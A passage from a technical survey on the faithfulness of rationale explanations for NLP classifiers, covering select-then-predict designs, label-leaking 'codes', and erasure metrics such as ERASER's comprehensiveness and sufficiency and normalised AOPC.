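Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of the steps, in a design called predict-select-verify. A classifier first predicts a label from the full text, and a selector then looks for an extract from which the same classifier predicts the same label. This is in effect a post-hoc explanation with a built-in check. The selector runs after the classifier has made its decision, so it cannot influence that decision or reduce accuracy.

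The check shows that the extract is enough to produce the label, but not that it contains everything the classifier used. If the classifier labelled the full text negative because of "Iran", it might well give the same label to "disappointed" alone, and "disappointed" would pass the check. Zheng and colleagues object that the classifier's output for a mostly masked text may be arbitrary, since such texts are unlike its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg had anticipated part of this problem by including randomly masked texts in training.

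### Whether people can predict the selector

If people understood how a selector works, they could notice that it was making hidden decisions. Zheng and colleagues tested how well two selectors, HardKuma and the earlier design of Lei and colleagues, allow this. They trained both to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, then replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives with words of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". They used BERT to generate replacements that fitted the sentence and a dictionary of synonyms to reject those that changed the meaning. Human raters checked 100 altered sentences and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment, and that the original extract would still support the label in all 91.

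Among swaps that left the predicted label unchanged, 33.5% changed the extract for HardKuma and 22.6% did for the older model. Most of these changes added or removed one word. In the older model, 78.3% of the changes affected the replaced word, which is unsurprising because a selector may treat a synonym differently. In HardKuma, only 29.6% did, and the others were often five or more words away from the replaced word.

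Ju and colleagues searched for rewordings that would change the extract, but these swaps were not chosen that way. The extracts remain faithful, since the predictor did receive different words after the swap, but the changes make it hard to say what the selector bases its choices on.

Zheng and colleagues then asked graduate students with a background in machine learning to predict the selectors' behaviour. The students saw ten examples of extracts before and after a swap. For each of 20 further sentences, they chose between the model's actual pair of extracts and a mismatched pair. They were right in 45 of 80 cases, or 56%, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in six. More examples might have helped, but the result is not evidence that the students had learned from the extracts how the selectors worked.

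### Controlling the words left behind

Researchers had tried to prevent codes before these criticisms appeared. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) used the term degeneration for the failure in which an extract encodes the label in trivial features such as punctuation or position. They suspected it in the model of Lei and colleagues. This model, trained on short passages about the appearance of beers, tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of the passages begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The evidence is only suggestive, because colour may also affect a beer's rating. But the model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full passage, so the colours were at least a poor substitute for the rest of the passage.

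Their remedy relies on the fact that a code leaves the real evidence outside the extract. They add a complement predictor, a network that learns to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the predictor's error on the extract and L_c the complement predictor's error on the remaining words, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; L_p - L_c + h),$$

where h is a margin that the developer sets. The penalty disappears only when the remaining words are worse for predicting the label than the extract by at least h. A selector that passes on a comma and leaves "superb" behind would therefore pay for it.

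Yu and colleagues also tried giving the selector a label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. This raises accuracy, but makes it very easy for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. The table shows the accuracy of predictions from the extract and from the remaining words, both for passages about the appearance of beers and for classifying the relation between two things named in a sentence.

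| Model | Beer: extract | Beer: remaining words | Relations: extract | Relations: remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei et al. | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Lei et al. with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Selector given a label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

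When the selector received a label and no control was in place, the beer extracts gave almost the same accuracy as the full passages (87.1%). But the words left out of the extracts gave 85.8%, more than the words left out by random selection. The selector had left nearly all the evidence outside the extract, as one would expect if it was using a code to pass on the label. Complement control reduced the accuracy from the left-out words to 73.6%. It made much less difference for the original model, which had no label to pass on.

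Even 73.6% is well above the 50% expected from guessing on this balanced task, so the extracts still omitted useful words. Zheng and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A selector could pass on all the informative words and also include the first word or two as a code. The complement predictor could then predict little from the remaining words, so the penalty would vanish. But complement control affects only which words reach the main predictor, not how it uses them, so that predictor could ignore everything except the code. The informative words would only make the extract look more reasonable.

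### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues explain how a code can develop by accident. A full stop appears in both positive and negative reviews, so it carries no information about the label. But suppose that, early in training, the selector by chance picks a full stop from 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the labels are equally common, 60% of the extracts with a full stop are positive, and the predictor learns to treat it as a weak sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews more often, so the imbalance grows. In one example, which Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the entire extract from a positive beer review was a full stop.

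To show that a predictor can learn from meaningless extracts, Liu and colleagues removed the selector's reward for accuracy, so that it picked a random tenth of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments judged beer aroma with about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained very little real evidence about aroma.

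The 58% may understate that evidence, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. The 95% accuracy also did not carry over to new reviews. A selector that picks words at random cannot encode the label in its choices, so the predictor most likely memorised accidental features of its training examples. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate such a code, but it does show that high training accuracy is no evidence that the extracts contain good reasons. This is a problem because the selector normally learns from that accuracy.

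Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector whose task is to find an extract that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, a misleading extract is harder to find, because negative reviews contain less praise. Training then makes the predictor assign equal probabilities to both labels for whatever the attacker selects, so full stops lose their influence.

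A negative review may contain real praise, and the attacker will find it. Liu and colleagues calculate that this does limited harm. If a phrase of praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor still learns to give it at least a 0.75 probability of being positive.

On beer reviews, the attacker often succeeded against an ordinary select-then-predict model, but only about 50% of the time, close to chance, against one with the remedy. This is encouraging, though the predictor had trained against that same attacker, and a different attacker might succeed more often. With the remedy, the extracts also agreed more with human annotations in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points, and in all three hotel-review settings. Agreement with people measures plausibility, but it is relevant here because a selector that passes information through punctuation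 would score badly. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains are individually uncertain.

Earlier designs also set selectors against each other. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains one selector on positive reviews and another on negative reviews, and rewards both for extracts that pass as coming from positive reviews. Punctuation is a poor choice for the first selector because the second can easily match it. The paper's argument that this prevents degeneration treats a text as an unordered collection of independent words, so it does not cover codes that use position. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) offers formal guarantees for a classifier that receives features from either a helpful or an adversarial selector, without knowing which, and may answer "Don't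 know!".

One can also look for codes after training. Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with a random half of the features masked. Because the evaluator never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn the selector's code and should fail on an extract that is informative only through a code. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes extracts that pass this test even though they were built using nothing from the model except its predicted labels. These extracts consist of words statistically typical of the predicted label, and with ten tokens per film review, the evaluator's accuracy on them was 83.7%.

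These extracts resemble those of the disguised selector that Zheng and colleagues describe, and would be as difficult for the attacker. The attacker could easily expose the word-counting model by selecting two words from a positive review. It would detect no fault in a predictor that treats "disappointed" as negative, because that predictor uses the word in its ordinary sense. Attackers and evaluators can detect codes between the selector and the predictor, but a dominant selector can determine the prediction without a code.

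### A guarantee about the predictor only

Defenders of these models can reply that nobody claimed the guarantee covered more. Jain and colleagues state that FRESH's extracts are faithful "with respect to pred", the predictor. They also acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose a particular extract, and that it is unclear how the predictor uses it. Neither the word-counting model nor the "Iran" example contradicts the guarantee as they state it.

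The reply is correct, but it makes the guarantee less useful to someone who wants to know why a review received its label, because the selector and the predictor produce that label together. Zheng and colleagues compare the extract to the row of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer uses only those numbers, yet nobody presents them as an explanation of the label, because a black box produced them. The comparison is a little unfair to extracts, because people can read an extract but not a row of numbers. However, being readable also means that an extract can give people a false impression of the whole model.

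The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the selector. A rule that always takes the last sentence of a review would leave nothing hidden, since its choice cannot depend on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise suggest a selector that summarises the text without access to the task, but say that no existing model has one. Even FRESH, which does not reward its extractor for developing a code, takes its extracts from a model trained to predict the labels.

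Developers still present the general design as interpretable. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call it "interpretable-by-design" and improve small models by training them on a stronger model's extracts and predictions. If the stronger model used a code, the smaller ones could learn it too.

To detect the influence of "Iran", a user would have to replace the word in the review and rerun both the selector and the predictor, which means testing the whole model as a black box.

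## Erasing words from the input: the ERASER measures

Researchers usually test post-hoc explanations by erasing the tokens that an explanation calls important and measuring how far the label's probability falls. Early papers used different datasets and measures, so their results were hard to compare. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) released *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark meant to provide a common standard. Its two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are still used. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to large language models, with explanations from LIME and a version of SHAP.

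### The datasets and agreement with people

ERASER puts seven existing datasets into one format. Each text comes with its correct label and a human rationale, the words or sentences that people marked as evidence for that label.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Share marked (training texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment, from a medical trial report | 4,761 | 1% |
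| BoolQ | yes/no question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 7% |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative review | 774 | 9% |
| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a passage is right | 303 | 17% |
| CoS-E | commonsense question with five possible answers | 28 | 27% |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27% |

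A human rationale is normally enough to justify the label, but it may leave out other evidence. The original annotators of the film reviews marked about 9% of each text. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in a sample of reviews, the share rose to 19%. Annotators agreed fairly well about what to mark, with scores ranging from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

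ERASER measures plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. Suppose a person marks "superb" and "brilliant" in "superb brilliant film" and the model selects only "superb". The selected word is right, so precision is 1. The model found one of the two marked words, so recall is 0.5, and the F1 score that combines precision and recall is 0.67. A second measure divides the number of words the rationales share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The result here is 0.5, which does not count as a match because a match must score above 0.5.

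For an attribution, the software lowers a threshold through the token scores, computes precision and recall at each step, and reports the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The faithfulness measures make no use of the human marks. Let F(x) be the probability of the predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

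$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r),$$

where x \ r is the text without the rationale and F(r) is the probability of the same label from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the classifier should lose confidence when it loses the words it used. Sufficiency should be low, because those words should support the label without help from the rest.

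Both terms come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which used them as conditions for a good rationale and trained separate predictors to check them. DeYoung and colleagues instead run the original classifier on the rationale and on the remaining words, which takes only two extra runs per text. Their approach also tests what this particular classifier uses, whereas a new network might learn to use words that the original ignores. The drawback is that the classifier has to process fragments unlike the texts it was trained on.

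The table applies both measures to the small classifier. For the input "superb brilliant film", the probability stays at 0.9 as long as "superb" or "brilliant" remains, and falls to 0.1 when both are erased.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0 | 0.8 |
| "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | 0.8 | 0 |
| all three words | 0.8 | 0 |

For a rationale of one word, comprehensiveness is the word's occlusion score. "Superb" scores as badly on comprehensiveness as "film", which the classifier ignores, but its sufficiency is as good as that of both words of praise together. We need both measures to see that "superb" is enough for the label but not necessary.

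Conversely, in the classifier that requires both words of praise, "superb" scores 0.8 on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is as high as possible, but the word alone does not support the label.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found both patterns in rationales that people had marked in real texts. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. That rationale had perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because the other attack was still in the text. In an e-SNLI example, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. Erasing these two words lowered the label's probability by 0.999, but keeping only these two lowered it by 0.998.

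Sufficiency is based on the classifier's confidence in its own label, which may be wrong. Carton and colleagues found that when a classifier received only the human rationale on MultiRC, its accuracy rose even though its probability for its original label fell by about 0.15 on average. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise found that good sufficiency scores do not predict whether rationales will improve classification.

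### Choosing how many tokens to erase

Selecting the whole text gets the best possible score on both measures, as the last row of the table shows. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* ruled this out with a third condition, compactness, which limits the number of selected words and separate pieces. ERASER has no such measure, but for attributions its software fixes the length of the rationale by taking the highest-scoring tokens up to the average length of a human rationale in that dataset.

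To depend less on a single cut, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and compute

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big(F(x) - F(x \setminus r_k)\big),$$

where |B| = 5 is the number of cuts and r_k contains the tokens selected at cut k. At k = 0 the text is still intact, so the first term is 0. If erasing the tokens at the five cuts lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the average is 1.32 divided by 6, or 0.22. Averaged sufficiency replaces x \ r_k with r_k. DeYoung and colleagues call these averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve", after a similar measure for image classifiers.

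### The first results

DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged measures to compare attention weights, gradients and LIME with random scores. The table gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second for the five datasets on which they used BERT with a recurrent network on top. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but later comparisons followed the same pattern.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
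|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

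LIME did best on both measures on all five datasets. Its negative sufficiency score on MultiRC means that the classifier was more confident when given only the tokens LIME selected than when given the full text.

Attention did worst of the three methods on comprehensiveness, though it often matched human rationales best. On Movie Reviews, its agreement with them was 0.417, compared with 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. It also had the highest agreement on four of the other six datasets. A developer who judged explanations by their resemblance to human ones would therefore have chosen attention for film reviews, although LIME scored best on the erasure measures. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency was worse than random, meaning that the tokens with the most attention supported the label less well than tokens drawn by chance.

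The two measures also rank attention and gradients differently. Gradients have better comprehensiveness on all five datasets, but attention has better sufficiency on all but e-SNLI. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal is possible. However, most of the differences in sufficiency are only about 0.01, so they are weak grounds for preferring attention.

### Why select-then-predict models have no score

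DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that classify from an extract, including Lei and colleagues' design. They did not report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models, which they considered "inherently faithful" because of the exclusion guarantee.

The scores would also be hard to interpret. If we test only the predictor, sufficiency is always 0, because the rationale is already the predictor's whole input and keeping just the rationale changes nothing. Erasing the rationale leaves an empty input, so comprehensiveness is as high as erasing all of the predictor's input can make it. The model that signals its label by the number of words it extracts would therefore get excellent scores.

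Alternatively, we could run the selector again after erasing the rationale. If a model extracts "superb" from "superb brilliant film" and we erase that word, the selector may pick "brilliant" instead. The label then stays positive and comprehensiveness is 0, although the predictor used only "superb" the first time.

Leaving out the scores is therefore defensible, but it leaves ERASER without a common measure of faithfulness for the two kinds of model. It doesn't compare their plausibility directly either, since it scores extracts by overlap with the human rationale and attributions by the area under a curve. Only their task performance can be compared. On Movie Reviews, the full-text classifier had an F1 of 0.970, while the extract models built on BERT scored between 0.860 and 0.920. On FEVER, the best extract model scored 0.877 and the full-text classifier 0.870.

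The results reflect any accuracy a model loses by using extracts, but not the benefit of knowing what its predictor received. The comparison also favors such models in one respect, because those labeled "inherently faithful" are not tested for faithfulness, even though the guarantee does not cover the selector.

Later work often kept this division. Glockner and colleagues reported accuracy and agreement with human rationales for their one-sentence model. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022) evaluated post-hoc explanations with erasure scores but select-then-predict models only by predictive performance, again on the grounds that such models are inherently faithful.

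An exception is *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), which applied ERASER's measures to both kinds of model on five datasets. FRESH and another select-then-predict model scored high on faithfulness but low on task performance, while an ordinary classifier explained with integrated gradients did the opposite. This fits the usual account of the trade-off, but the high faithfulness scores may partly follow from the select-then-predict design, as in the predictor-only test above. Chan and colleagues also propose training a classifier directly to score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which makes those scores less useful as an independent test of its explanations.

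### Scores depend on the cut

Setting the cutoff at the length of human rationales makes it depend on the instructions given to annotators. In the film reviews, annotators marked roughly twice as much of the text when asked for all the evidence. The same attribution for the same classifier could therefore get a different score. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that the cutoff is hard to choose without human rationales, and that using a different one for each dataset prevents comparison between datasets.

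Averaging reduces the problem, but researchers still have to choose the cuts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) leaves out ERASER's 1% cut, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Sun averages over every possible cut and counts how often the label changes, so when there are two labels, a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.60 is not counted. Results with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

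The same percentage covers different numbers of tokens in long and short texts. The top 1% is about 48 tokens in an average Evidence Inference document and a sixth of a token in an average e-SNLI pair, which the software has to round to one token or none.

Once the cut is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. For "superb brilliant film", Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, while LIME's default settings give about 0.33, 0.33 and 0.14. Both methods rank "film" last, so they get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though LIME gives a positive score to a word that the classifier ignores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists "soft" versions of both measures that use the scores themselves and don't need a cut.

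### Words that can replace one another

Erasing several words at once helps with redundancy, as the small classifier shows. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) averages the fall in probability over every number of erased words, from none to all. With the order "superb", "brilliant", "film", the falls are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so comprehensiveness is 0.4. If "film" comes second, the probability does not fall until all three words are erased, and comprehensiveness is only 0.2. The ranking that puts both words of praise first now scores higher.

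A perfect explanation can still get a low comprehensiveness score. Suppose a 200-word review contains 30 words of praise, any one of which is enough for a probability of 0.9. ERASER's cuts erase 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. Even if an attribution ranks all the praise first, some of it remains after each of the first three cuts, so the probability falls only at the last two. Averaged comprehensiveness is then 0.27. If a single word decided the label, a perfect ranking would score 0.67. Attainable scores can also differ between models for similar reasons.

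Carton and colleagues suggest detecting redundancy by removing words from a rationale at random. Dropping "brilliant" from the rationale "superb brilliant" leaves sufficiency at 0 but lowers comprehensiveness from 0.8 to 0, which indicates that the words can replace each other. In the classifier that needs both words, the same removal worsens sufficiency from 0 to 0.8 and leaves comprehensiveness at 0.8, which indicates that the classifier relies on them in combination. Dropping "film" from a rationale of all three words changes neither number, so "film" is irrelevant.

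Carton and colleagues applied this test to human rationales and found that those for film reviews were largely redundant, while those for e-SNLI and MultiRC contained words or sentences that depended on one another. A good explanation may therefore be more likely to get a low comprehensiveness score on film reviews.

### LIME and the test use the same operation

LIME fits its scores to the effects of deleting words, the same operation ERASER uses to test them. Han and colleagues found that erasure-based methods have an advantage in erasure tests, so LIME's success in the first results is unsurprising. Those results show that LIME predicts the effects of deletion well, which is useful to someone who wants to know those effects, but they are weaker evidence that LIME is more faithful than gradients.

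Ju and colleagues argue that an erasure test uses one attribution method as the standard for judging another. They compared occlusion with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a BERT classifier for film-review sentences. Marg averages over likely replacements for a word, as predicted by BERT, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the other words with padding symbols. They scored the three methods on versions of the test that changed the text in different ways, where a higher score is better.

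| Change made by the test | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace them with words that BERT suggests | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled its own procedure. Marg's lead was small, but a researcher could have presented any of the three as the best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a similar problem with another kind of test, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Complete methods, such as integrated gradients, pass it automatically.

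However, a method that resembles the test does not always score well. Zaman and Belinkov applied ERASER's averaged measures to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. LIME scored 0.297 on comprehensiveness, below simple gradient saliency at 0.316. All 13 variants they tested for explaining the predicted label scored between 0.278 and 0.316. They conclude that the measures cannot properly distinguish the methods, and attribute this to noise from the unnatural inputs that erasure creates.

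Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, we could search for the ranking of words that optimises them instead of using LIME. Their search tries each word as the most important, keeps up to 100 of the most promising partial rankings, and extends these one word at a time. On film-review sentences, the resulting rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740 and sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of the five standard methods. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

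Zhou and Shah recommend using the search, and found little evidence that it merely exploits quirks of the classifier. But anyone who hesitates to call its rankings the most faithful available must think that faithfulness involves more than these two scores. One reason to hesitate is that *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that developers can raise both scores sharply without changing a model's predictions on ordinary texts. Zhou and Shah want researchers to judge explanations by whether they measurably help people with practical tasks, such as finding a spurious correlation before a model goes into use.

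## Why scores from different models cannot be compared directly: NAOPC

Researchers also use comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare models. They apply one attribution method to two classifiers and conclude that the one with better scores has more faithful explanations. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare models this way, several of them to show that a new design or training method makes a model easier to explain. B-cos BERT's 14.6-point lead over ordinary BERT comes from a similar comparison. Edin and colleagues object that two models can get different scores even when both models' explanations are exactly right.

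### Four small models

Their first example uses two linear models with four features, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when erased:

$$f_{\text{even}} = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$
$$f_{\text{concentrated}} = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

With all four features present, both models output 1. Each output is a plain sum, so the weights are a perfect attribution. Comprehensiveness here is calculated by erasing the features one at a time, most important first, and averaging how far the output has fallen from 1 after each step. Sufficiency is the same average with the least important feature erased first, so the most important ones are kept longest.

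| Model | Erased first | Fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 erasures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | most important | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Even | least important | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated | most important | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated | least important | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The concentrated model scores better on both measures only because it relies on fewer features. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable, but think researchers should measure it separately, for example by how evenly the attribution scores are spread. The agreement between the two measures isn't extra evidence either, because a better score on one guarantees a better score on the other. In any linear model with four features whose output falls from 1 to 0, the two averages add up to 1.25.

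Interactions between features also affect the scores. In another pair of models, one feature of each pair is enough (OR), or both are necessary (AND):

$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4).$$

The OR model's output falls fastest when x₁ and x₂ are removed first. The falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.6. The output falls slowest when one feature from each pair is removed first and x₁ or x₂ is removed last. The falls are then 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.325. In the AND model, removing one feature from each pair is enough to bring the output to 0. The fastest order gives falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925, and the slowest gives 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.65.

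So the worst possible ranking for the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

### Rescaling by the attainable range

Edin and colleagues propose normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, which places a score between the lowest and highest scores that any order of erasure could get for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}.$$

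This formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The equation in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, apparently by mistake, since every score would then lie between −1 and 0.

After normalisation, the exact attributions of both linear models score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, the best possible values. The table shows how much the normalised value of the same raw score can differ between models.

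| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | A raw score of 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | (unattainable) |

### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries all N! orders in which N tokens can be removed, which is 479,001,600 orders for 12 tokens. The order of removal doesn't affect the model's output for a given set of missing tokens, so a program could save time by storing the output for each set. Twelve tokens would then need only 4,096 model runs, but a review of 52 words, the median in one of the paper's datasets, would still need about 4.5 × 10^15.

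For longer texts, Edin and colleagues adapt the beam search that Zhou and Shah used to look for high-scoring explanations. In each round, the search adds one token and keeps only the B partial orders with the highest total fall in output so far. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. Together the searches take about B × N² runs, while an ordinary AOPC score takes N.

If B is too small, the search can miss the limit. With B at 1 on the OR model, erasing any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search starts with x₃, it erases x₄ next, because that gives an immediate fall of 0.3, and it ends with an average of 0.4 instead of 0.6. With B at 3, it must keep a candidate that erases x₁ or x₂ after the first round, and it finds the correct limit. Beam search can underestimate the upper limit or overestimate the lower one,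 but never the reverse, so a normalised score above 1 or below 0 is a sign that the beam was too narrow.

Edin and colleagues choose B by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A value of 5 was enough for four of their datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, even though its news items have a median length of 37 words. They suspect that the classifiers for that dataset respond to certain groups of tokens only when the whole group is removed, as the OR model does, but have not confirmed this.

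With B at 5, computing the limits for BERT on a single A100 GPU took about a minute for a 100-token input and about ten minutes for a 512-token input. At that rate, a thousand 512-token inputs would take about a week. However, the limits do not depend on the attribution method, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on the same model and texts.

### How the rankings change

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers, built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods and five datasets. They first ran the exhaustive search on 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens. The upper limit of comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

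They then ranked the models and the attribution methods by score, with and without normalisation. The table gives the agreement between the two rankings as a Kendall coefficient, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if half of all pairs change places.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
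| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A coefficient of 0.25 means that about three in eight comparisons between models were reversed. This is the largest change in the table, but only three of the classifiers were trained for AG-News, and with three models a single swapped pair lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33. The sufficiency results on Yelp and SST-2 are better evidence because they involve six models, and more than a quarter of the comparisons there were reversed.

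The rankings of methods changed less, partly because normalisation cannot reorder methods on a single text. For a given model and text, it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number. It can change the order only in the average over many texts, where it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. Suppose method A scores 0.60 and method B 0.50 on a text where scores can range from 0 to 0.8, and they score 0.04 and 0.08 on a text where the range is 0 to 0.1. A has the higher raw average, 0.32 to 0.29, but after normalisation B leads by 0.71 to 0.58. It isn't obvious that B is the better method, since its lead comes from a difference of 0.04 on a text where erasure hardly changes the model's output.

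Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores except when ranking methods on a single model. They would normalise even when comparing copies of a model that differ only in the training seed. This is a reasonable precaution, but no two of their twelve classifiers differ only in seed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their results show that the eleven earlier studies' conclusions about models need rechecking, but they did not rerun those studies, and some of the conclusions may well be correct.

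Normalisation made less difference for long texts. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens in a long text do not affect the model's output, and a calculation with the even model supports their explanation. Adding 96 irrelevant tokens to its four features raises the upper limit to 0.99 and reduces the lower limit to 0.02, so the raw and normalised scores are almost the same. This happens only when the average covers every step. ERASER's five cuts stop at half the tokens, so a perfect ranking can still score low on a long text whose important words can replace one another.

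Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa counterpart. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines tokens in ways that break the methods' assumptions, such as that tokens contribute independently. Alternatively, the RoBERTa model's upper limit may be a poor standard for an explanation.

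### A cheaper correction

Carton and colleagues had already proposed a normalisation in 2020 that needs only one extra run of the model. They measure the null difference D, which is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the text is empty. In ERASER's notation, their normalised scores are

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{D}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{D},$$

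with values outside the range from 0 to 1 set to the nearer end. Higher is better for both. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) later used the same measures, with a sequence of zeros as the empty text.

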